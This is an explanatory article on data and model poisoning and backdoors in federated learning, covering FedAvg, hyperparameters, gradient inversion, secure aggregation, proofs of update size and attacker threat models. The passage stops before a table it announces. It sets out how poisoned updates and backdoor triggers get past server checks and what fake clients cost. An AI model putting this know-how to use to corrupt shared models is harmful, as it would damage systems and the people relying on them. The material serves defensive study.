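# Data poisoning in federated learning and how hyperparameters affect resistance to it

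## How federated learning trains a shared model, and which settings it has

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions that hold them. A central server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data, and the server merges what they send back into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Phones hold photos and typed messages that would be useful for training but are often too private to collect.

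Because the data never leave the participants, the server cannot check them. A participant can corrupt its own training examples, which is called data poisoning, and so damage the shared model or plant hidden behaviour in it. How well this works depends partly on hyperparameters, the settings the operator fixes before training, such as how much the model changes at each learning step. Lachnit and Karame (2025) found in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* that changing only the honest participants' settings can weaken attacks that plant hidden behaviour and shorten how long that behaviour lasts, even with no other defence.

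### Many phones or a few institutions

Participants are usually called clients. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of system by their clients. In a cross-device system, the clients are large numbers of phones or similar devices. Only a small fraction of them take part in each round (a cycle of sending out the model, training locally and merging), and they cannot carry information from one round to the next. In a cross-silo system, the clients are large institutions, most of which take part in every round and can carry information between rounds.

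Google's Gboard keyboard is a cross-device system. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reported that all production Gboard language models that learn from user data now use federated learning with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what a model reveals about any one person. These models predict the next word and support typing by sliding a finger across the keys. Phones are unreliable participants. McMahan and colleagues expected them to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, for a small number of rounds a day. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which each round also has a fixed length, and phones too slow to finish within it drop out.

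The Cancer AI Alliance is a cross-silo system whose four clients are Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CAIA Launches Scalable Federated Learning Platform to Accelerate Cancer Research*, the alliance's first projects draw on data from more than a million patients. Fred Hutch (2026) described eight pilot projects, one of which aims to predict which patients with bone metastases would gain most from early radiation. Each participating centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its de-identified records and sends the resulting weights to a central location for merging. The centres then test the merged model on the remaining 30%. The project was still a trial of the platform, and its leader hoped to have a model running within months.

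### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the standard procedure in both kinds of system. There are $N$ clients, and client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples. The shared model at round $t$ is made up of a list of numbers, called parameters and written $\theta^t$. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of $M$ clients and sends them $\theta^t$.

Each of these clients then runs stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary way of training neural networks. It takes a small batch of its examples and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, a number that measures the model's error on the batch. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client moves its copy of the model the other way:

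$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\, g(\theta_k)$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. The client repeats this for as many batches as its settings prescribe, which leaves it with a local model $\theta_k^t$, and it sends back the difference from the model it received. This difference is its update:

$$\Delta_k^t = \theta_k^t - \theta^t$$

The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the shared model, so that a client with twice as many examples counts twice as much:

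$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta_s \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, \Delta_k^t$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the server learning rate. Plain FedAvg sets it to 1, so the formula gives the weighted average of the local models.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks can produce a useful model when the networks start training from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss over the whole training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this second result, since every client in a round starts from $\theta^t$.

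We can work through a round by hand if the model has only two parameters. For example, the model $\hat{y} = ax + b$ predicts a number $y$ from a number $x$, and its shared parameters start at $(a, b) = (1, 0)$. The loss on an example is half the squared error, so if the error is $e = ax + b - y$, the gradient is $(ex, e)$. Three clients train with a learning rate of 0.1, one example per batch, and one pass over their data.

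| Client | Examples $(x, y)$ | Path of the local model | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (1, 0) → (1.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 0) → (0.8, −0.1) | (−0.2, −0.1) |
| C | (1, 2), then (2, 3.3) | (1, 0) → (1.1, 0.1) → (1.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) |

For client A, the model predicts 1 where the right answer is 3, so $e = -2$, the gradient is $(-2, -2)$, and the step adds 0.2 to both parameters. Client C has two examples, so it takes two steps, the second starting where the first ended. C holds half of the four examples, so the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½. The average update is (0.15, 0.125), which makes the new shared model (1.15, 0.125). The updates from A and B changed the slope $a$ by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the whole change in slope came from C.

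### The clients' settings

In the set-up Lachnit and Karame study, the server chooses the training settings before the first round and sends the same ones to every client. They also tried letting each client draw its own settings at random. Training failed in four of six runs, with the model classifying fewer than 25% of test images correctly, though each of these runs also included attackers. They test mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training.

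The learning rate $\eta$ scales every local step. Operators often lower it during training. For example, Lachnit and Karame multiply it by 0.999 after each round, which reduces a starting value of 0.1 to about 0.037 after 1,000 rounds.

Momentum and weight decay both change the direction of the step. With momentum $\mu$ and weight decay $\lambda$, local step number $s$ becomes

$$v_s = g_s + \lambda\theta_s + \mu v_{s-1}, \qquad \theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta v_s$$

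Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step, so steps grow longer while successive gradients point in similar directions. If the gradient stayed constant, a momentum of 0.9 would lengthen the steps towards ten times their plain size. The sum starts at zero in each round, so a client that takes only a few steps never gets the full effect. With the same constant gradient, the fourteenth step would be about 7.7 times the plain size. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero in proportion to its size, which makes the model less likely to rely on a few very large values. A common setting is 0.0005, which shrinks each parameter by 0.005% per step at a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum.

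Batch size $B$ is the number of examples behind each gradient, and local epochs $E$ is the number of passes a client makes over its data in one round. Together with the size of the dataset they fix how many steps a client takes before it reports back:

$$\text{local steps} = E \left\lfloor \frac{n_k}{B} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, because this count ignores an incomplete last batch. Most of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame surveyed have honest clients make 2 epochs, and a batch size of 64 is the most common. A client with 500 examples then has 7 full batches per pass and takes 14 steps. Lachnit and Karame recommend 10 epochs at batch size 32, which gives 15 full batches per pass and 150 steps. The client processes about five times as many examples as before, but it moves the model more than ten times as often. (Software that also trains on the incomplete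 batch would take 16 and 160 steps.)

### Data that differ between clients

If every client's data looked like a random sample of the whole (independent and identically distributed, or IID), more local steps per round would only help, because each client's loss would on average equal the loss over everyone's data. Real clients' data is rarely IID. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and one hospital sees older patients than the next. With non-IID data, each client's training moves its model towards what suits that client, and the longer it trains, the further the model can move. Reddi and colleagues call this movement away from the best shared model "client drift".

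McMahan and colleagues measured both effects on the handwritten digits, with 100 clients of 600 images each and 10 clients per round. In one version they shuffled the images before dividing them among the clients. In the other they sorted the images by digit first, so that most clients had images of only two digits. The table gives the number of rounds until the model classified 99% of test images correctly, with the learning rate tuned separately for each row.

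| Local epochs | Batch size | Local steps | Rounds, shuffled | Rounds, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1 | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 600 | 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 34 | 350 |
| 5 | 10 | 300 | 20 | 229 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

Extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of almost 35 on shuffled data, but by less than 3 on sorted data. On sorted data, training with five full-batch local steps per round took more rounds than training with one. Too much local work can also disrupt training in some models. When a network was trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, very large numbers of local epochs made training stall or diverge.

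Sorting by label is an extreme case, and researchers now mostly simulate non-IID clients with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. A single number $\alpha$, the concentration parameter, controls how uneven the shares are. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), each client draws its own mix of classes this way. The more common variant in work on poisoning goes label by label. For each label $c$ with $n_c$ examples in total, the experimenter draws one share per client, and client $k$ receives

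$$n_{k,c} = p_{k,c}\, n_c, \qquad (p_{1,c}, \dots, p_{N,c}) \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$$

*Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses this rule with $\alpha$ from 0.001, where almost all examples of a label go to one client, up to 1. Lachnit and Karame use 0.9, which gives a fairly mild skew, though the split is still far from uniform. With 100 clients and the 5,000 training images that CIFAR-10 has per class, the average client gets 50 images of each class, and the distribution's variance implies a standard deviation of about 52. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation would be about 150.

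The label-by-label variant also makes the clients unequal in size. At $\alpha = 0.9$, clients hold 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 165. With 2 epochs and a batch size of 64, a client with 335 images takes 10 local steps and one with 665 takes 20. The larger client's update also gets twice the weight in the average.

### The server's settings

The number of clients per round, $M$, sets how many updates the server averages. On the sorted digits, with 5 epochs and batch size 10, McMahan and colleagues needed 956 rounds with one client per round, 206 with ten and 97 with all hundred. Systems with many clients can use only a small fraction of them at once. In McMahan and colleagues' largest experiment, each round used 200 of more than 500,000 clients.

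The server learning rate $\eta_s$ scales the combined step. In the example with three clients, a value of 0.5 would have moved the model to (1.075, 0.0625) and a value of 2 to (1.3, 0.25). Reddi and colleagues showed that the customary value of 1 is not necessarily the best, and that a fairly large server rate with a small enough client rate can reduce, but not eliminate, the harm from differences between clients' data. In their analysis, the client rate has to fall over time, because a constant client rate leaves a drift that never disappears.

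The number of rounds $T$ sets how long training lasts. With 10 of 100 clients participating in each round and no attacker, Lachnit and Karame's model reached about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds.

Operators can replace the averaging formula, but few do. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms. All offer FedAvg, but only three list a robust aggregation rule, which replaces the plain average and is meant to limit the effect of bad updates.

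### Poisoning, and three ways to measure it

In data poisoning, a malicious client corrupts its examples or their labels and then trains as instructed. If client B in the example above had changed its label from 1 to 5, its update would have been (0.6, 0.3) instead of (−0.2, −0.1), and the shared slope would have risen to 1.35. In model poisoning, the client alters the training procedure or the update itself, so B could have sent any pair of numbers.

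Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack, which Chen and colleagues call a Byzantine attack, lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, but the model behaves normally on other inputs. The trigger can be an artificial mark, such as a white rectangle in the corner of an image, or a natural property, such as a car being green.

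An untargeted attack shows up in main-task accuracy, the share of clean test examples that the model $f$ classifies correctly:

$$\text{main-task accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x, y) \in D_{\text{test}} : f(x) = y\}|}{|D_{\text{test}}|}$$

A working backdoor can leave that number almost unchanged, so it needs a measure of its own. The attack success rate, which Lachnit and Karame call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs $X^*$ that receive the attacker's chosen label $y^*$:

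$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y^*\}|}{|X^*|}$$

The right baseline for this rate is sometimes above zero. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses at random gives the attacker's label to 10% of inputs. A perfect model with no backdoor would also score 10% if the attacker's label were correct for a tenth of the triggered images.

Backdoors tend to fade once the attacker stops, as honest clients go on training the model. If the attack ends at round $t_0$, the backdoor lifespan at a threshold of 50% is

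$$\text{lifespan} = \max\{t : \text{attack success rate of } \theta^t > 0.5\} - t_0$$

If an attack ends at round 1,200 and the backdoor's success rate is last above 50% at round 1,350, the backdoor has a lifespan of 150 rounds. Only the last round above that threshold counts, so the rate may have dropped below 50% and recovered in between.

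## What keeping data on the device protects, and what it hides from the server

Clients send only model updates to the server, so someone who breaks into it finds no photographs or patient records. But each client computes its update from its examples, so the server can sometimes reconstruct those examples from the update.

### What an update can reveal

The two-parameter model $\hat{y} = ax + b$ from the previous section shows how this works. A client with one example takes one step, so its update is $-\eta(ex, e)$, and dividing the first number by the second gives $x$. Client A sent (0.2, 0.2), so its $x$ was 1. The server has the learning rate, 0.1, so it can calculate that the error was −2. The model had predicted 1, so the right answer was 3, and the server has A's whole dataset. Client C took two steps and sent (0.3, 0.2). The same division gives 1.5, which is the average of C's two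 values of $x$ and equal to neither.

The same relation holds in any layer of a neural network that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of these attacks, distinguish attackers who solve such equations from attackers who search. A searching attacker starts from random data $x'$ with labels $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until it matches the observed gradient $g$:

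$$\min_{x',\, y'} \; \mathrm{Dist}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x'_i, y'_i),\; g\right) + w R(x')$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and Dist measures how far apart the two gradients are. The term $R$ penalises implausible data, such as images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $w$ is the weight of that penalty.

Both kinds of attack work best on a single gradient. In FedSGD, a simpler relative of FedAvg, each client takes one step on all its data, so the server receives a single gradient. With FedAvg it receives only the total of many steps. Du and colleagues proved that reconstruction becomes much harder as the number of local steps grows. In their experiments, the attacks worked only early in training, and simple measures such as rounding the updates defeated them. Du and colleagues concluded that the threat to practical systems is limited.

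Du and colleagues had written that a server that only observes could recover just one image by solving equations, and only from shallow networks. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) weakens that conclusion. Its attack recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large photo collection, by observing an honestly trained network. The attack used one FedSGD round, so each client took one local step.

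More local steps do not always make reconstruction much harder. *SOMP* (2026) tested an attack on GPT-2, a small language model, which clients trained on film reviews using FedAvg with a batch size of 4. The reconstructed text's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the original and is 100 for a perfect match, was 99.1 after 2 local epochs and 95.7 after 20. The low learning rate of 0.0001 may explain part of this. A low rate changes the model little during local training, so every step starts from nearly the same parameters and the update stays close to a multiple of a single gradient. In *No More Guessing* (2026), more local computation did make reconstructions of a client's 1,024 census records less accurate, but that attack required the server to set the model's weights in a special way.

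Du and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the server has the client's learning rate, number of epochs and batch size, because it usually would not. But a server that sets these values itself, as in Lachnit and Karame's set-up, already has them.

An attacker may also want to know only whether a particular record was in the training data. This attack, called membership inference, works because models typically perform better on examples they were trained on (*FedEM*, 2025). If the model's loss on a patient's record is unusually low, the record was probably in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients with bone metastases, knowing that the record was included would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

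The attacks above assume that the server sees each client's individual update. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore treats its results, which come mostly from tests with one example and one local step, as a worst case without protection. Secure aggregation and differential privacy would both make the attacks harder.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. In SecAgg, the protocol Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for each parameter. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

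We can use the slope updates of clients A, B and C, which were 0.2, −0.2 and 0.3. Because the average is weighted, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples, which gives 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying by 10 turns these into the whole numbers 2, −2 and 6. All further arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap around after 99 and −2 becomes 98. Suppose A and B agreed on the mask 37, A and C on 85, and B and C on 54.

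| Client | Value | Masks | Client sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −37 − 85 | 80 |
| B | 98 | +37 − 54 | 81 |
| C | 6 | +85 + 54 | 45 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server divides 6 by 10 and then by 4, the number of examples, which gives 0.15, the same change in slope as before. Each number it received was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so the server can't learn anything from any one of them alone.

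A client that drops out leaves its masks uncancelled. Clients therefore give one another shares of the secrets behind their masks in advance, so that the remaining clients can help the server reconstruct the masks of any that drop out. But if a client was only slow, the server could then remove these masks from its update when it arrives. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client also adds a private mask to prevent this. Masking between all pairs of clients also takes a lot of work in large systems. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the later protocol SecAgg+ pairs each client with only a few others, which reduces the server's work from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$.

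The sum can still reveal a lot when few clients contribute to it. If A and C worked with the server, they could subtract their own updates from the sum to obtain B's. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) puts the minimum number of clients for acceptable privacy and accuracy between 100 and 10,000, depending on the application. The Cancer AI Alliance, with four clients, is far below that range. A malicious server can also send crafted models to particular clients to extract their data. Clients can guard against this by comparing short fingerprints of the models they received.

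### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation does not limit what the sum or the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does, by making the result of training almost equally likely whether or not any one person took part. A training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

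for every set $S$ of possible results and every two collections of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. In federated learning the unit of protection is often a whole client.

If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the model can raise an observer's estimate of the odds that a given person took part by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An observer who starts with a 50% estimate of the probability can reach at most 52.5% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 73% when $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the limit is 99.995%, which rules out very little. $\delta$ allows for a small probability that this limit fails, so operators set it close to zero.

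Google announced in 2022 that it had trained a Spanish next-word model for Gboard with a guarantee of $\rho = 0.81$ in a related measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy. The standard conversion is

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.4 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. This is a weak guarantee in the worst case, although it does not mean that any known attack can learn that much.

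To obtain such a guarantee, a system usually clips each update to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum. This also affects how far a poisoned update can move the model. Each client could instead add enough noise to protect its own update from the server, but in *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider this impractical in many situations because the noise makes the model much less accurate.

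### Why the server cannot check for poisoning

Suppose client B changes its label from 1 to 5, as in the previous section. Without secure aggregation, the server sees B's update of (0.6, 0.3). An honest client whose example was (2, 5) would send the same update. To tell the two apart, the server would need to see the example and know its correct label.

With secure aggregation, the server cannot see the update either. B's value in the table becomes 6 instead of 98, so B sends 89 instead of 81, and both look like random numbers. The shared slope still rises to 1.35. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the server may also lack data of its own to test the combined model on. Even with such data, the test could miss a backdoor.

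Secure aggregation also makes it easier to send an extremely large update, because nobody sees its size. Lycklama and colleagues note that a client can also break the original protocol by using inconsistent masks, which produces an arbitrary sum. The protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result when clients cheat.

### Proving that an update is small enough

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Several systems use such proofs to let the server enforce a maximum size on updates it cannot see.

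In RoFL, the client first sends a commitment to every number in its update. The commitment prevents the server from reading the number and the client from changing it later. The server can still add commitments, which preserves secure aggregation. The client then proves that every number lies within a bound. If the limit is on the length of the whole update, the client must also prove that the sum of the squares is small enough. It needs both proofs because the arithmetic wraps around, so the squares of very large numbers could add up to a small total.

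For a model with 262,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues measured an upload of 51 MB per client when each client had to prove that every number in its update was within a bound. This was 48 times the size of the plain update. Proving a bound on the update's length instead raised the upload to 75 MB. Creating either proof took more than two and a half minutes on a fast machine and about eight minutes or more on a slow one.

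The server can save time by checking only a random sample of the numbers in an update, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the numbers in a malicious update exceed the bound, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. In RoFL's tests, sampling cut the proof time from 154 seconds to 9 on the fast machine. Across four training tasks, rounds then took between 1.3 and 21 times as long as with ordinary secure aggregation.

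Bell and colleagues reject this kind of sampling in a similar system because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few numbers by a large amount. Lycklama and colleagues accept that such an attack is possible but think it would have to be extremely sophisticated. Sampling also cannot replace the full check when the bound applies to the update's length, because a single oversized number can make the sum of squares wrap around.

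*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update into shares and distributes them to the others with a proof that the update is valid. If up to $m$ clients may be malicious, any $m$ shares reveal nothing about the update, but $m + 1$ are enough to reconstruct it. The clients verify the proof on their shares and then add up only the shares of valid updates. EIFFeL can enforce any public rule that the operator can write as additions and multiplications, so it can check more than an update's size. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, it trained a model for handwritten digits to the same accuracy as without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per round.

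However, the amount each client must send grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues compared this amount with the amounts for RoFL and their own two protocols, ACORN-detect and ACORN-robust. The table is for a setting where up to 5% of clients are malicious and up to 5% drop out.

| Method | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,144 parameters |
|---|---|---|
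| Plain updates | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | over 2 MB | over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

Bell and colleagues extrapolated the 240 GB for EIFFeL and the 2 MB for RoFL from other settings. ACORN needs much less communication because a client commits to its whole update in 256 bits, while RoFL needs a separate commitment for each number in the update. An ACORN client still needs up to 80 seconds of computation for an update of 250,000 numbers.

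When ACORN-detect detects that a client has cheated, the round fails. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues warn that a single attacker can use this to stop training altogether. ACORN-robust removes the offending updates and continues, but it needs more exchanges between clients and server, and its privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol. Its communication rises to 14 MB if a third of the clients may be malicious and a third may drop out.

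The proofs can need even fewer resources if clients split their updates into shares and send each share to a different server. In *PINE*, Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2024) reduced the extra communication needed to prove an update's length to a few percent for large updates. This arrangement protects privacy only if the servers do not pool their shares. People in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations have struggled to set it up.

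A proof of size cannot show that the labels are correct. If the maximum length in the example were 0.5, client B's poisoned update would shrink from (0.6, 0.3) to about (0.45, 0.22). The shared slope would still reach 1.31, compared with 1.15 without poisoning. The limit is much more useful against model poisoning, where B could otherwise send a number in the thousands.

### Trusted hardware and group sums

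Some processors have a secure enclave, which runs a program that the machine's owner cannot alter or observe. The system in *Papaya* (2021) uses one to add up the clients' masks, while the ordinary server adds up the masked updates. The enclave then sends the server what it needs to remove the total mask. Each mask can be generated from a 128-bit seed, so each client sends the enclave the same small amount of data however large the model is.

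This makes secure aggregation more efficient, but the enclave cannot inspect updates because it has no access to them. An enclave could check updates if each client sent its full update, which would be about 1 MB for 262,000 parameters at four bytes each. Clients would also have to trust the hardware and the checking program.

The server can also divide the clients into random groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and inspect the group sums. Suppose honest updates vary independently and one client in a group of $g$ sends a bad update. Averaging divides the effect of the bad update by $g$ but the honest variation by only $\sqrt{g}$, so the bad update stands out $\sqrt{g}$ times less than it would if the server saw it alone. This is about 3 times less in groups of ten and 10 times less in groups of 100. Smaller groups make poisoning easier to find, but they hide each honest client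 among fewer others, and groups of ten are well below Bell and colleagues' minimum of 100.

### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues compare nine industry platforms. Four list secure aggregation (FATE, IBM FL, MindSpore FL and PaddleFL), seven list differential privacy, and only MindSpore FL lists trusted hardware. They conclude that poisoning research should not assume that secure aggregation always hides individual updates from the server.

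Their table only partly supports this. It lists secure aggregation, computation on encrypted data or secure multi-party computation for seven of the nine platforms, and each of these can be used to hide individual updates. The table also shows what platforms support, which may differ from what operators use. Google's entry, TensorFlow Federated, is a simulator listed with only differential privacy, yet Bell and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report that large deployments for predictive typing use secure aggregation. Operators therefore need to check which features are active in their own system before choosing a defence that relies on reading individual updates.

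## Deciding which attackers to assume

A threat model is a written statement of the attackers a system should withstand. Operators need one before they choose defences, because a defence that works when attackers control one phone in 10,000 may fail when they control one hospital in ten. The easiest way to write a threat model is to decide on each property of the attacker separately.

### The attacker's goal

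In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider untargeted attacks a serious threat to deployed systems. A company might want a rival's service to work slightly worse, and a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80% could go unnoticed for a long time because the operator would have no way of knowing that 85% was possible.

A backdoor suits an attacker who wants one particular result, such as a keyboard that suggests a certain brand after certain words. If the trigger is an artificial mark rather than a natural property that some inputs already have, the attacker must also be able to add it to inputs once the model is in use. This is easy for someone typing on their own phone, but in a hospital it would require access to the scans or records the model reads.

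Institutions also have to consider accidents. A hospital has little to gain from sabotaging a model it plans to use, but it can easily export mislabeled records by mistake. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a deliberate untargeted attack and an arbitrary system failure are the same for the purpose of detection. A threat model for hospitals can therefore cover both.

### What the attacker knows

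An attacker who controls a client has that client's data and training settings. Some published attacks also require the honest clients' updates. Chen and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic, partly because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the round's deadline.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule the server uses to combine updates, while Lachnit and Karame assume that the attacker doesn't. The first assumption is safer for the operator, because a defence that depends on keeping the rule secret fails once the rule gets out. In a group of hospitals, the members probably agreed on the rule together, so an attacker among them would already know it.

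How much an attacker knows about the model depends on the kind of system. A phone's keyboard uses a different model from the one in training, so an attacker can't learn about the model in training by using the keyboard. The attacker has to break into a phone and wait for the server to pick it. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that only two kinds of untargeted attacker are practical. The first corrupts data once, before training, without seeing the model. The second takes over whole clients, sees the model whenever the server picks one of them, and adapts its updates each time.

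This conclusion applies better to phones than to institutions. A participating hospital receives the model in every round, so someone there could tailor corrupted data to the model without breaking into anything.

### Control of the data or of the whole client

Phone users can corrupt their own data by typing whatever they like. An attacker who wants to change the update the phone sends must get past the phone's security and alter the training program. Corrupting data is therefore much easier, but it gives the attacker less control, because the phone will only send updates that some set of examples would produce.

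Some systems prevent clients from choosing their updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google now uses to train Gboard models. Phones upload encrypted training examples, and secure enclaves on Google's servers do the training. An attacker who takes over a phone can still upload false examples but no longer computes the update. Intel's OpenFL keeps training on the clients' machines but runs it inside enclaves, so the server can check which program produced each update.

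Institutions run their own machines, so an administrator or an intruder could control both the data and the program. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk in this setting, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they don't limit the damage if one member's network is breached.

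### How large a share of clients is malicious

The share of clients that the attacker controls is the most disputed part of the threat model. In about half of the 15 attack papers that Lachnit and Karame surveyed, the attacker has a fixed pool of clients, ranging from 1% to 30% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker with 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would control 250 million phones. They put the realistic maximum at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

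Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their security, pay for access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build a new one. The attacker would then have to avoid detection by anti-malware services and Android's own checks, and might need engineers to keep the code working as the app and its training tasks change. A team able to do this could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach more than 10% of clients, but could probably control the server too.

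Chen and colleagues also criticise the high shares of malicious clients assumed in earlier work, but they propose 1% to 10%, at least ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits. In a network of a billion phones, 1% is ten million phones. Chen and colleagues simulate only 100 clients, so a single malicious client is already 1%, and their range may partly reflect the size of the simulation.

The cost argument is weaker for models trained on fewer phones. Google trains Gboard's language models separately by language and country, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimated the populations at between 0.8 and 16.6 million phones. The smallest, for Portuguese in Portugal, had about 830,000. At $25 each, 0.01% of those phones (83) would cost about $2,100, and even 1% would cost about $208,000. In both cases, the attacker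 would also have to pay for breaking into the phones and keeping them undetected.

Malware could also make large attacks cheaper to run. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue that infected phones could each produce bad updates on their own, without a central computer to coordinate them. This removes the cost and risk of running a botnet, but the malware still has to reach the phones. They put a typical successful attack at 20% of clients, which would mean infecting 200,000 phones in a system with a million.

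When the members of a federation are institutions, a single attacker is already a large share of them. One hospital in ten is 10%, and one of the four centres in the Cancer AI Alliance is 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues call such shares unrealistic for phones, but in federations this small they are the lowest possible if there is any attacker at all.

### Real devices or fake accounts

An attacker may not need to control any real clients. Cao and Gong (2022) considered it unrealistic to take over a large fraction of the real clients in a system with millions, so in *MPAF* they proposed the first model-poisoning attack based on fake ones. An attacker can run many fake clients on one computer with software that imitates a phone.

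If a system has $H$ honest clients and anyone can join, the number of fake clients needed for a malicious share $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{\alpha H}{1 - \alpha}$$

With 1,000 honest clients, 111 fake ones make up 10% of the total, 250 make up 20%, and 1,000 make up half.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compared fake clients with compromised ones, which are real devices under the attacker's control. It also tested a mixture, in which the attacker uses data from a few compromised clients to generate similar data for many fake ones. The table shows untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with about 20% malicious clients. The server used the median of the updates for each parameter instead of the average.

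| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

The accuracies show that an attacker with data from one real client can do almost as much damage as one with data from 200. The costs are less informative because the difference between them follows from assumptions. Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 runs the target application, which makes a compromised client 100 times as expensive as a fake one.

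Whether fake clients are plausible depends on how clients join. Mozaffari and colleagues think large apps such as Gboard and Siri can keep fake clients out, but consider them a threat to apps built on third-party code and to social networks that already have many fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave fake clients out of their estimates, arguing that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. Their limits of 0.1% and 0.01% therefore apply only to systems that verify their clients. A consortium that admits members by contract can exclude fake institutions much more easily.

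### How often the server picks malicious clients

A malicious client can only act in the rounds for which the server picks it. If $m$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server picks $M$ different clients at random, the probability that exactly $j$ of them are malicious is

$$\Pr[X = j] = \frac{\binom{m}{j}\binom{N-m}{M-j}}{\binom{N}{M}}$$

The table gives the results for 100 clients with 10 per round.

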